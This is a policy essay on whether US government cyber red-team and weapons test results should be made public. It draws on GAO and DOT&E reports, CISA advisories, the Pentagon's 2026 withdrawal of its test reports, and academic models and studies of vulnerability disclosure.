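GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) went to the Senate Armed Services Committee when the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapons. The auditors read reports of cyber tests from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes, chosen to cover every service. They concluded that in most weapons under development, testers routinely found flaws that could defeat the weapon's mission.

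GAO does not name the programmes it interviewed or the test reports it read. It says it was "deliberately vague" in places so that nobody could recognise a weapon from the details, and it illustrates the report with drawings of fictitious weapons. The Pentagon reviewed the text for security before clearing it for release, and GAO promised Congress a classified briefing on the findings.

What remained for the public was a set of short anecdotes:

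- Two testers needed an hour to get into one weapon system and a day to take full control of it.
- Testers made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.
- One system's intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped looking at it.
- Testers crashed another system by rebooting it, and the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed anyway.
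- One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws that an earlier test had found, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

These anecdotes explain why systems failed, which DOT&E's verdicts do not. "Not survivable" could mean that a brilliant attacker found an obscure flaw or that the system used a default password anyone could look up, as in many of GAO's cases. A programme manager can learn from the case of the alarm that was always red without knowing which weapon it was attached to.

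Anecdotes can also mislead, and GAO is fairly careful with them. It tells of a tester who guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, but it also prints a Pentagon official's objection that such times are a poor measure of security because a determined enemy has months. It warns that a weapon's flaws may be fixed before troops receive it, and that nobody should generalise from its sample of nine programmes. Still, readers have to trust its claim about "most" weapons, because outsiders cannot check which tests GAO chose or how many weapons the five stories cover.

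GAO's interviews offer some evidence that publishing lessons without naming the weapons is not enough. Many of the officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cyber test. Some officials whose systems had been tested dismissed the tests as unrealistic, saying the testers had more information or access than an enemy would. Testers and the National Security Agency replied that this help makes up for an enemy's greater time and money. Officials this confident could easily assume that a report on unnamed weapons was about someone else's. GAO also made no recommendations in the report, so no office had a formal duty to respond to it.

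### Restricted reports and their public versions

In its audits of civilian agencies, GAO more often keeps the agency's name and removes the technical detail, through what it calls a sensitivity review. GAO sends its draft to the audited agency, which comments on the findings and separately marks any information it considers too sensitive to publish. If the marked passages matter to the findings, GAO issues two reports. The agency and the relevant congressional committees get the full report, under restrictions. The public gets a version without the marked passages, and GAO normally states at the start that a fuller version exists and what kind of information is missing.

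GAO's *Information Security* (2018), on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, shows how a report can inform the public about an agency's security repairs without revealing how to break into it. GAO had made 195 recommendations to the agency in a restricted report that June. The public version, released in December, withheld the technical weaknesses but reported that the agency had carried out 102 of the 184 technical recommendations by early August, which left 82 to finish. CISA's account of the SILENTSHIELD test describes the attack in much more detail but gives no such count.

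The procedure depends on the agency honestly marking which parts of its draft are too sensitive to publish. The agency is judging the sensitivity of its own failures, and it can mark everything, as the Pentagon did with the F-35 report. Less extreme overmarking is harder to spot because the public can't see what was removed. The committees that receive the full text can notice it by comparing the two versions.

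GAO offered a classified briefing to cover what the public weapons report left out. A briefing is quick and less likely to leak than a document, but unless staff took notes, a committee member who joins two years later will have no record of it to read.

### Pooling many tests

An aggregate report protects organisations better than an anonymous case does, because no single organisation's story appears in it. It can also supply the rates missing from individual cases.

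CISA has published yearly summaries of its risk and vulnerability assessments, which are shorter than its red-team operations but also include attempts to break in. For the fiscal 2022 summary, it pooled 121 assessments and calculated how often each technique had succeeded at each stage of an attack. The testers most often got in through valid accounts, including former employees' accounts that nobody had closed. Valid accounts were used in 54 percent of successful attempts. An agency with a small budget can use a figure like that to decide what to fix first, which it can't do with one dramatic story about a password file.

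The figures describe the organisations that CISA tested, many of which had asked for the test. These may be more careful than average, or they may have asked because they already suspected trouble. Readers also cannot compare hospitals with power companies unless CISA reports their results separately, and the more groups it divides the results into, the easier it becomes to guess who is in each one.

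The UK's National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, used pooled results to hold the government to account. Its report *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025) drew on independent assessments of 58 critical government IT systems and found significant gaps in their defences, including several poorly developed basic safeguards. For these assessments, departments rated their own systems against a common standard and outside reviewers checked the ratings, without trying to break in. The auditors also reported that departments were still using at least 228 outdated systems, and that the government did not know how vulnerable those were to attack.

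The audit office did not publish a ranking of the 58 systems, but it could still identify who was responsible because it criticised the government's overall programme, which the Cabinet Office runs. The House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee questioned senior officials about the findings and published its own report that May. A pooled result can therefore still be tied to a named official if one office is in charge of the whole group. This works less well when a single department has neglected its own systems, since its minister can blame the result on other systems in the group.

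### Who answers for an anonymous failure

The main objection to withholding names is that nobody in particular has to answer for a failure. Officials from the programme that left 19 of 20 known flaws in its weapon told GAO that they had a solution, but that it hadn't been put in place because of a contractor's error. Without the programme's name, readers of GAO's report can't ask which contractor was at fault or whether the Pentagon paid for the work. Nor can they question the civilian agency that took two weeks to patch its server. The technology site ITPro reported in the headline of *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* that nobody had noticed for five months, which embarrassed the federal government in general but no official by name.

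Withholding the name also keeps outsiders from tracking whether an agency fixes its problems. Readers of DOT&E's reports could see that the F-35 still had cyber deficiencies after four years. But if CISA tests the SILENTSHIELD agency again in 2027 and publishes another anonymous advisory, readers will not know that it is the same agency.

CISA could partly answer this case by saying that the people who can fix the problems already know about them, so public shaming would presumably add little. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices Across* (Bennet, 2026) reports that CISA gave each organisation its own detailed findings report after the 2026 tests. In the SILENTSHIELD test, CISA also spent three months helping the agency improve. There is reason to doubt that this is enough. The Pentagon's auditors found that its components often did not act on the findings they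 had, and according to CISA's own advisory on the infrastructure operator, the operator's leaders knew about the flaw and left it.

CISA could also argue that it needs people to be frank with it. That argument is strong for private operators, who can refuse a test and who get confidentiality in return for consenting. It is weaker for civilian agencies, which can't refuse and whose officials have a duty to cooperate. Frankness still matters during the months of joint repair work. CISA could protect it by naming the agency a year or two later, once the agency had fixed the vulnerabilities, but it has not explained why it doesn't do so.

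GAO answers that Congress can learn the names, through the classified briefing for the weapons report and through the restricted version for civilian agencies. This meets the objection better than CISA's reply does, since a committee can at least demand an explanation from the right programme. The public still has to rely on the committee to do so.

CISA's model should be best at teaching other defenders, but the evidence for this is limited. The lessons do spread. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, passed on the August 2026 advisory within two days. But CISA has not published any count of organisations that changed something after reading an advisory. The advisories themselves are a little discouraging. In July 2024 CISA warned that a federal agency had missed an intruder because staff did not read their alerts and teams did not talk to each other. Two years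 later it reported almost the same failures at another government body.

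## The case for keeping results inside government

CISA withholds names and DOT&E withholds methods, but both accept that outsiders should learn something from a test. Several times since 2001, Pentagon officials have decided that outsiders should learn less, or nothing. They argue that it is enough for the engineers who repair weapons and the committees that fund them to see the results, and that adversaries can read any report released to the public.

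Officials have mostly made this case in statements of a sentence or two, which this paragraph combines. A weakness in a fighter may stay useful to an enemy for much longer than a flaw in an office network, because weapons can stay in service for decades and repairs are slow. The Pentagon launched the F-35 programme 32 years ago, as POGO points out, and the aircraft is still in production. It still had cyber deficiencies three years after DOT&E urged the programme to correct them promptly. Nobody can recall a report that an enemy has already copied. Proponents also argue that repairs don't require publicity, because cleared officials and the defence committees can read the full text. This last claim is the weakest, given how often Pentagon components have failed to act on findings they already had.

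In 2026 the department added a warning that adversaries could use AI and other tools to turn "disparate, unclassified data points" into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*). This aggregation argument applies even to a report in which every sentence is harmless on its own.

The department gave no example of such a profile, but somebody could plausibly build one from public documents. DOT&E's entry on the Pentagon's certificate system names a component that failed its cyber test, the company that built it, and the date of the decision to deploy it fully. An analyst could add the company's job adverts, which may mention the software its engineers use, and then look up known flaws in that software. Together these documents show an attacker where to start, even though none of them describes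 how to break in. A patient analyst could always do this for one system, but an AI model could perhaps do it for every system in 25 years of reports, which would explain why the department worries about old editions as well as new ones.

The department could have classified the collection of DOT&E reports under the compilation clause of the classification order, but it has not said that it did. It relied on the aggregation argument while leaving the reports unclassified, so no official had to identify what they reveal together.

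### The withdrawals after 2001 and in 2006

The Pentagon took DOT&E's annual reports off its website after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Tom Christie, who directed the office from July 2001 to January 2005, later told the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, that "the thinking was, why advertise that our weapons don't work". The remark is ambiguous, because officials might want to hide a weapon's failure from enemies, taxpayers or both. Christie favoured putting the reports back online and said anything too sensitive could go into the classified version that the law allowed.

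The withdrawal kept very little secret. Reporters and the public could still ask for a printed copy, and a trade publisher sold electronic access. A foreign intelligence service could presumably have obtained one as easily as a journalist did. Printed copies would have slowed someone trying to combine many reports, but they slowed voters and congressional staff just as much. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed that the department had not posted the reports since 2001 and declined to say why. Officials later reversed the policy. By May 2026, according to POGO, DOT&E's website listed every annual report since 2000.

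The 2006 case comes closer to a red-team finding. The Pentagon's inspector general examined the network that links radars, missile sites and command centres for the ground-based missile defence system. According to a Federal Computer Week account reproduced in Truthdig's *Defense Dept. Removes Critical Report from Website*, the inspector general found that the Missile Defense Agency and Boeing, the main contractor, allowed groups of staff to share passwords on an unencrypted part of the network. The network also lacked automatic logs of what each user did.

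The magazine reported these findings on March 16 and followed up in print. The department then removed the report from the inspector general's website and would not say why.

The case for keeping the missile defence report secret is stronger than for most of what the Pentagon has withheld since. The report named the system and described weaknesses that an intruder could use, and nothing in the published account indicates that anyone had fixed them. It would have been easy to write down a good reason for removing it. But the removal came after the press coverage, and the magazine had kept a copy and made it available, so removing the whole report drew attention to the weaknesses without keeping them secret. An inspector general who had doubts about the text could have taken out the detail about passwords before publishing it.

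### The two editions of the fiscal 2021 report

DOT&E made its next, more systematic attempt in December 2021, when its acting head, Raymond O'Toole, announced plans for two versions of its annual report. The public version would appear as usual, and a fuller one, marked CUI, would go to Congress and Pentagon staff. O'Toole said that some unclassified information "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands". The armed services would decide what counted as CUI for each weapon.

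The services could already add comments to the report. This arrangement also let them decide which of the tester's unclassified findings the public would see.

According to its own notes, the public edition, released in early 2022, left out information on 22 programmes. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* lists them. The entry for the Marine Corps' CH-53K helicopter, which had needed more than 100 technical fixes, described the aircraft and listed test events but gave no assessment. DOT&E moved everything about how well the Ford-class aircraft carrier's combat system detects and defeats threats into the restricted edition, along with details of shortfalls in the Pentagon's cyber testing facilities. The public edition did report that upgrades to the Air Force's air operations centre were effective and suitable, and withheld only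 the details as CUI.

Some of the information DOT&E restricted could help an enemy, most obviously the limits of a carrier's defences and the vulnerability of a transport aircraft to gunfire and missiles. A complete list of the contractors on the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture is less obviously useful, but an enemy could use it to attack them one by one, which is the kind of case the aggregation argument describes.

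### What the leak revealed

POGO obtained the CUI edition and shared it with Breaking Defense, so outsiders could for once compare the withheld material with officials' reason for withholding it. The reporters counted 58 programmes with information or recommendations marked CUI, whereas officials had acknowledged 22 in the public edition. Without the leak, readers of at least 36 entries would have had no warning that anything was missing and could not have known to ask for it.

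Breaking Defense then went through the F-35 entry in detail.

| Missing from the public F-35 entry | Where it was already public |
|---|---|
| the number of known deficiencies, without their nature | earlier DOT&E reports |
| references to cyber vulnerabilities | earlier DOT&E reports |
| too little money for retesting software after changes | similar criticism in earlier DOT&E reports |
| how often aircraft were available and how reliable they were | earlier DOT&E reports |
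| shortages of engines and spare parts | congressional hearings and public briefings |
| the weapons the aircraft carries | open sources that anyone could find with a web search |

POGO's Dan Grazier, who analysed the leaked text, accepted that officials should classify details of how visible the aircraft is to radar, specific cyber vulnerabilities, and data that would let an enemy exploit a deficiency. He found none of these in the withheld passages, which he called "embarrassing to the Pentagon and its contractors".

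One reply is the aggregation argument, that every item in the table could be harmless alone and still contribute to a profile. But withholding a fact from one document prevents aggregation only if the fact is hard to find elsewhere, and these facts about the F-35 were not hard to find. An adversary could take the engine shortage from the congressional hearing and the list of weapons from the web.

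The F-35 entry may not be typical, though. The F-35 is the most expensive weapon in American history and probably the most closely watched, so more is public about it than about almost anything else the Pentagon buys. The restricted passages on a radar-hunting missile or the missile defence system may have contained more new information, and Breaking Defense did not examine those entries in the same depth. The leak shows that the services marked a good deal of harmless material in one important entry and that DOT&E understated how much it had withheld overall, but it doesn't show that every marking was unjustified.

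DOT&E returned to a single public report in January 2023. Nickolas Guertin, its director by then, still defended the CUI edition, writing that two documents had let the office be "more transparent with congressional and DOD personnel". His point has some merit, since testers can write more frankly when they know the public won't see a passage. He wrote that the office had dropped the practice "in consultation with Congress" and that a single report complied with "both the spirit and letter" of the law. Congress had tightened the law's wording by amendment in December 2022.

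The new edition gives some idea of what the old one may have left out. In fiscal 2021 DOT&E restricted its findings on how well the Army's augmented-reality goggles performed, but a year later it published the results of a new test. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges*, soldiers did better in simulated missions with their existing equipment than with the goggles, most reported at least one symptom such as nausea or eyestrain, and the goggles had not improved on deficiencies found in earlier tests. An enemy could learn from these results that American soldiers were unlikely to wear the goggles soon, but the Army and its contractor, Microsoft, had more to lose from publication.

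Cyber findings also returned. DOT&E raised doubts about whether a hypersonic missile could survive a cyberattack and listed cyber survivability as one of a new training jet's most important problems. It also reported that the Pentagon was not running realistic cyber tests on the commercial side of the cloud services it used. All three name a system or a gap without giving a method.

Doubts about CUI markings had spread beyond DOT&E. *Pentagon Ordered to Review Its New Practice of Concealing Documents* (2023) describes a seven-page Pentagon document labelled "CUI/NOT FOR RELEASE", although the department had already released, or planned to release, everything in it. Congress used its annual spending bill to order a review of the practice. That evidently didn't fix the problem, because POGO wrote in July 2026 that the inspector general had recently complained of sloppy CUI marking.

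### Reports known only by their titles

An agency can also acknowledge that a report exists and publish nothing else. On December 11, 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general posted a notice of report DODIG-2026-030. The full title, which begins "Management Advisory", says only that the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the evaluation in "Enclosure 11" of a classified annex to the fiscal 2025 defence bill. The notice says the report is classified and no redacted version is available. It invites readers to file a Freedom of Information Act request, although Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold properly classified reports.

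Even the subject of this evaluation is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns cyber testing. This is still the most defensible kind of withholding in this section, because a committee asked a question in secret, an independent auditor answered it, and the classification order limits the secrecy. The notice also lets other members of Congress request the evaluation by number.

The blocked F-35 report, "F-35 Joint Strike Fighter: Update on Production and Modernisation Efforts", is a harder case because the Pentagon withheld it as CUI rather than classifying it. GAO completed the report on June 25, 2026, and has reviewed the programme every year since Congress ordered it to in 2005. *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by the South China Morning Post, quotes Jon Ludwigson, the GAO director responsible, as saying that none of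 GAO's earlier reviews of the programme's acquisition had been marked this way. Congress's four defence committees received the full text.

According to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*, the Pentagon gave no details about which information was CUI. That makes the decision difficult to judge, but GAO's other work on the same aircraft helps. In a report on F-35 maintenance published earlier that June, GAO found that the share of time aircraft could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025, while the share of time they could fly all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent. In November GAO reported that the Pentagon's property system had no record of about 17,000 F-35 parts worth $1.3 billion, according to Cook (2026), *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B*.

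An enemy planning a war would surely like to know that fewer than half of the aircraft are ready at a given time. If officials let GAO publish that, they need a specific reason to withhold a report on production and upgrades. One possible reason is that a report on upgrades could reveal which aircraft lack which equipment. POGO writes that a delayed upgrade has forced the military to accept some jets without their main radar. But that would justify cutting passages, as GAO does after its usual sensitivity reviews, and would not normally justify withholding the whole report.

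The marking also raises doubts about whether the right people still see all the findings. Britain, which helped develop the F-35 and flies it, had not seen the report by September, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026). *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?* (Pugliese, 2026) reported in November that Canada, which plans to buy the aircraft, would not say whether it had received a copy. Allied air forces have pilots and budgets at stake, and in earlier years they could read GAO's findings on its website.

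### The removal of July 30, 2026

Five weeks after GAO finished the F-35 report, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. Its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to them on July 30, according to *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*, published by the Ukrainian news site Kurs. The department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". An anonymous defence official told Responsible Statecraft that the office had moved the reports to a secure extranet, where only authorised people "supporting the defense mission" could read them.

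Readers of the extranet need a Common Access Card. This is the military's standard identity card, which requires an FBI background check and goes to some military, government and contractor staff. An employee of the company that built a failed weapon may therefore be able to read the results for that weapon, while a reporter or an engineer at a civilian agency cannot.

Removing the links did not work as DOT&E intended. On August 17, POGO found the files still on the same public website, where anyone who knew the address or used a search engine could open them. POGO then put copies in its own archive. The official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not deny that the old addresses worked.

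This makes the removal very hard to defend as a protection against AI. A hostile intelligence service has had up to 25 years to download the reports, and a program that gathers documents automatically can find them without a menu. People who visit the page once, fail to find the report and assume it is gone are the most likely to give up. The decision would make more sense as a first step towards keeping future reports off the open web, since adversaries can't have copied those yet. The official would not say whether that was the plan.

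DOT&E also put its current oversight list, which names the programmes it watches, behind the card. The list contains no test results, but it shows how many weapons still have an independent tester, and that number had just dropped. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. GAO found that the list shrank from 265 programmes to 173, while POGO gives figures of 251 and 152. By either count, more than a third of the programmes lost the office's oversight, and the public can no longer look up which ones on the office's own page.

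Senator Warren and Representative Norcross wrote to Hegseth on August 12, mainly about the staff cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Only the last of their 26 questions, "What analysis drove this decision?", concerns the missing reports. The two Democrats point out that the reports were all unclassified, so they can't see what justification the department might have. They write that the removal "appears to be an attempt to avoid disclosure", and they urge Hegseth to restore the reports immediately and keep publishing new ones.

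Warren and Norcross's letter makes a less precise legal argument than POGO does. It cites only section 139 of Title 10, and an official could reply that Congress has its unclassified copies. POGO cites a separate posting statute, which leaves less room for that reply, and a general wish for better security seems unlikely to override it.

The letter asked for answers by August 26. At the end of that month, Defense News reported that Hegseth had not replied and that the collection was still closed to anyone without a card. The only defence of the decision it cited was the AI argument, which an official had given to Federal News Network. According to the Ukrainian outlet Babel, Warren also accused the director of breaking promises of maximum transparency.

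Some critics claim more than the evidence supports. DOT&E removed favourable verdicts along with the bad ones, so the removal proves nothing about any weapon. Yet Grazier, by then at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that the need to hide the information was "proof positive" that American weapons were "garbage". Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, complained that the reports had already lost most of the detail that once let readers tell good weapons from bad. If he is right, recent editions are also less useful to an enemy, and the department had less reason to withdraw them.

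### The request for a wider power to withhold

Removing a web page doesn't stop anyone from requesting the same document under the Freedom of Information Act. The draft bill on CUI that the Pentagon sent to Congress in June 2026 would let the department refuse more of those requests. The Federation of American Scientists found that the department had sought a similar exemption every year from 2015 to 2021, and that Congress had rejected it each time. The department came closest to getting one in 2016, when the Senate Armed Services Committee put a version into its defence bill, but negotiators from the two chambers removed it.

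In 2021 the department made its fullest argument for withholding more unclassified records. Its lawyers wanted to protect military tactics and rules for using force, and they warned that disclosure could seriously endanger soldiers' lives and the defence of the homeland. They said cyber operations in particular would suffer without the change. But Roll Call's *Pentagon renews effort to withhold more unclassified records* (2021) points out that they gave no example of harmful disclosure in the ten years since the Supreme Court had narrowed the older exemption. The lack of examples seriously weakens the case, although officials might reply that describing the harm would make it worse.

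The 2026 draft, *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act*, would matter more for red-team results than the earlier requests did. The 2021 version dealt mainly with tactics and rules of engagement, while the 2026 draft covers vulnerabilities in defence programmes generally. An unclassified report on a weapon's cyber flaws would easily qualify for the exemption. The explanation attached to the draft also omits the lawyers' 2021 promise not to stretch the exemption to cover acquisitions or the oversight of contractors.

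The draft would also bind state and local governments. If the Pentagon shared designated findings about a base's water supply with the city that provides the water, the city could not release them, even where state law required it to.

In *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that the Secretary could satisfy every condition in the draft simply by saying so. It calls the result "super-classification" because the new label would lack the limits on real classification. The comparison is fair, but the claim about the Secretary's discretion is a little overstated. The draft requires that officials have "properly designated" the information as CUI and that exploiting the vulnerability would probably cause significant disruption or damage. A requester could argue about those points in court.

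The exemption should not apply to DOT&E's public annual report, which by law can't be CUI. It could cover the office's more detailed unclassified reports on individual systems, which readers of the annual report might request next.

On July 31 a coalition of transparency and press-freedom groups wrote to four congressional committees to oppose the proposed exemption. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, quotes the coalition's view that the proposal is "not a novel response to emerging security threats" but the latest of many attempts to weaken the law. The history since 2015 supports this view, because the department was asking for this kind of exemption well before it began to cite AI.

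Congress had not settled the matter by the autumn. The House passed its fiscal 2027 defence bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee's version failed to reach the floor in a vote of 50 to 46, and in mid-September POGO expected the two chambers to begin negotiating a final text. The House bill has a section on deputy directors of operational test and evaluation, according to the contents list on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. Hegseth's reorganisation had replaced the testing office's senior deputies with lower-ranking staff. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that six of the seven Senate subcommittees that drafted parts of the Senate bill met in closed session.

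## Does publication help attackers?

In July 2026 the Pentagon withdrew 25 years of test reports, assuming that adversaries could use them. CISA publishes the steps its own red teams take to break into networks because it assumes this will help other defenders more than attackers. Both assumptions could be right, because missiles and office networks differ in who can attack them and who can repair them.

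Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each assumption holds. He proposed rating any disclosure separately on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases, shown here with invented examples.

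| Case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | low | high | the published code of an encryption program |
| Military | high | low | the sailing date of a troopship |
| Information sharing | high | high | a warning about a flaw in software that thousands of organisations run |
| Public domain | low | low | a street map |

How much publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they can practise on the target. They can easily attack a firewall or a copy of a commercial program thousands of times, so they will probably find its weaknesses whether or not anyone publishes them. Secrecy works better against an intruder who gets only one try. Most weapons are closer to the one-try case, since an enemy can't buy a fighter jet and practise attacking its software.

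How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they could have learned the same thing privately. Armed forces know who their defenders are and can order them to make repairs, so Swire concluded that disclosure in a military setting tends to help only the attackers. Disclosure does more good when a system has many users and nobody can warn them privately or order them to make repairs.

*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) pointed out that Swire's ratings are only "high" or "low", with no numbers. They are good enough to sort the parts of a red-team report by risk, but not to estimate the size of any risk.

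### From the verdict to the working method

A target's name alone is almost worthless to an attacker, because everyone knows that the Pentagon has an F-35. The name becomes useful when it is published with a verdict. A spy agency that reads that one military system is "not survivable" can concentrate on it instead of trying twenty others, though it still has to find a way in. Engineers elsewhere learn very little from the verdict, so by Swire's ratings a recent verdict on a weapon is a mild version of the military case.

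Rates and counts carry the least risk. Attackers learn almost nothing new from CISA's pooled figures on break-ins, for example. This no longer holds when the group is very small. If an agency named nine commands and reported that the red team had broken into eight of them, attackers would know that any given one had probably been breached.

An account of an attack method can include both a general weakness and the details needed to exploit it. "Staff left administrator passwords on an open shared drive" describes a general weakness. Intruders have long known to look for it, and any engineer can search for such files in an afternoon. Publishing the file's location and the passwords in it would let an attacker straight in without teaching other defenders anything. Swire lists passwords and the combinations of safes among the things nobody should disclose. The hardest case is a working attack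 on a product that many organisations use, because publishing it would help both attackers and defenders a lot.

All these ratings depend on whether the owner has fixed the flaw. DOT&E's remark that one problem in the Pentagon's certificate component remained open is more sensitive than its remark that the programme office had mitigated the others. A working repair makes the method much safer to publish, but a flaw in a weapon system may affect hundreds of aircraft that get the repair at different times, and the method stays dangerous until all of them have it.

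Announcing a fix can also reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, says maintainers used to hide security fixes among unrelated changes, which worked reasonably well because few people would read thousands of altered lines. But a language model can read them quickly. The danger is smaller for weapons, because an enemy would need copies of both versions.

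### When the attacker may already know

The political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010) made the trade-off easier to calculate. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* asks when a government should release information that terrorists could use. Releasing facts about a particular target makes attackers more likely to learn of its weakness, but it may also make an attack less likely to succeed, because more people work on the defence.

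A simplified version of their argument uses two probabilities: p, the chance that the attacker knows of the weakness, and s, the chance that an attack on it succeeds. Expected harm is proportional to p × s, so the government should publish if doing so lowers that product. Suppose publication raises p to 0.9 but cuts s from 0.5 to 0.3 because the owner acts. If p was already 0.8, the product falls from 0.40 to 0.27 and the government should publish. If p was only 0.1, the product rises from 0.05 to 0.27 and the government should withhold the report. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two camps can disagree about the same report, since they often make different guesses about what the attacker already knows.

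Shapiro and Siegel suggest estimating p roughly by asking whether an outsider could easily observe the weakness. Anyone can see trains carrying dangerous chemicals near the Capitol, but finding out that airport detection swabs miss a certain explosive would take a good deal of research, so that fact should stay secret. A shortage of F-35 engines is easy to observe, like the trains, while a gap in a carrier's defences is hard to discover, like the flaw in the swabs.

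Shapiro and Siegel's example that best fits red-team results is a series of GAO reports on commercial nuclear power plants. The reports exposed weak defences and helped to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. Yet a reader could combine one of them with a newspaper story to infer how many attackers a plant was prepared to fight off. Publication probably helped both attackers and defenders, but Shapiro and Siegel's account suggests that it helped defenders more.

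They expect less benefit when the federal government controls the target, because it can share the facts internally and order repairs. This matches Swire's view and favours the Pentagon. But a military hierarchy loses much of the advantage that both models give it if it doesn't pass on its findings. The Washington think tank R Street, commenting on GAO's 2018 report in *Reducing Cyber Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*, argued that the Pentagon classified weapon flaws so highly that its own cyber staff could not learn what threatened their systems.

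Shapiro and Siegel also explicitly assume that the government wants what is best for society, which leaves out officials who hide results to protect a budget or a reputation. Swire took this up in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), where he separated the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on the discloser's competitive position. For a weapons programme, the closest equivalent to a competitor is probably another programme that wants the same money.

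### What happened when software flaws became public

Most of the measurements come from commercial software, where researchers can record attacks in bulk. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, which are computers that do no real work, so nearly all traffic reaching them is suspicious. They recorded traffic on 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. They then picked 328 known software flaws at random and counted attempts on each one using attack signatures, the recognisable patterns of particular attacks.

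At the start, 210 of the flaws had a patch, 80 were public without one, and 38 were still secret. By the last period only 5 were secret. Patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than the others. That sounds like an argument against patching, but the timing gives a better picture:

- Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and fell rapidly afterwards.
- A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, although they crept up again later.
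- A patch for a flaw that nobody had published caused a sudden rise in attacks, which then declined.

Attacks rose suddenly when the patch and the news came out together, presumably because attackers learned of the flaw before most users had installed the patch. Publication alone did not lead to a lasting increase. One weakness is that the researchers drew the flaws from a public database, so the "secret" flaws include only those that somebody later published.

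Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws disclosed in full to everybody with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. The total volume of attacks does not seem to have grown, so the main harm was that defenders had less time to respond. That matters a great deal to an organisation that is slow to install patches, as the SILENTSHIELD agency was.

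Working attack code shortens the time further. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that honeypots caught attacks on a Fortinet network product within six days of the release of such code. Earlier researchers, working from very few cases, fitted a curve to the incidents that followed a disclosure. The cumulative number of incidents C grew as C = I + S√M, where M is the time since attacks on the flaw began and I and S are constants fitted to each case. The square root means that attacks are most frequent at the start, so delaying publication helps most if the delay covers the weeks in which users patch.

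Many attackers don't bother with new flaws. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2017), in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, argued that criminals who attack at random will keep using their old tools as long as enough victims remain vulnerable. They tested the idea on records of attacks against more than one million computers and found that the effort of preparing a new attack deters such criminals. These criminals may therefore ignore a published flaw that is difficult to exploit.

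Publication also puts pressure on whoever has to make the repair. According to The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used data from 2001 to 2003 to compare how long vendors took to patch public flaws and flaws known only to the vendor. They concluded that early disclosure brought patches sooner. In a theoretical paper, Arora, Telang and Xu had argued for a private warning with a deadline rather than permanent secrecy or instant publication. But in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla found no good data showing that embarrassment leads vendors to write more secure software in the first place, and some anecdotes that it doesn't.

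### Do these findings apply to weapons?

These findings apply only in part, and not all of the differences favour secrecy. Honeypots record attackers who try every machine they can reach, and Arora and colleagues state that honeypots give no insight into targeted attacks on one organisation. An enemy who wants to disable a missile system has chosen the target in advance and may have years to prepare, so the behaviour of work-averse criminals is a poor guide to what that enemy will do.

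Publication also has smaller benefits for weapons than for commercial software. A software company may release a patch within weeks, and its customers can install it the same day. A weapon has to go through testing, and its repair may wait for the next large upgrade. Publishing an attack method at the start of that wait would leave the weapon exposed throughout. Arora and colleagues cite evidence that software vendors lose market value when their flaws become public. A Pentagon programme office has no share price, so publication may put less pressure on it to make repairs.

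However, the worst results in these studies come from publishing the details of a flaw or the code that exploits it, and DOT&E publishes neither. A study of DOT&E's practice would have to measure what attackers do when they learn only that a named system failed, and none of the software studies measures that. The studies support withholding a working attack method until the flaw is fixed, but they are weak evidence for withholding the fact that a system failed.

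Weapons also contain ordinary commercial programs, including the ones GAO found with default passwords. An enemy can practise attacking a copy of such a program as easily as a criminal can. That part of a weapon therefore belongs with firewalls in Swire's scheme, and secrecy protects it less than its owners may think.

### The mosaic argument in court

Lawyers call the aggregation argument the mosaic theory, and it was an established justification for government secrecy long before language models. A WNYC Studios radio interview described it as a favourite of the Reagan years.

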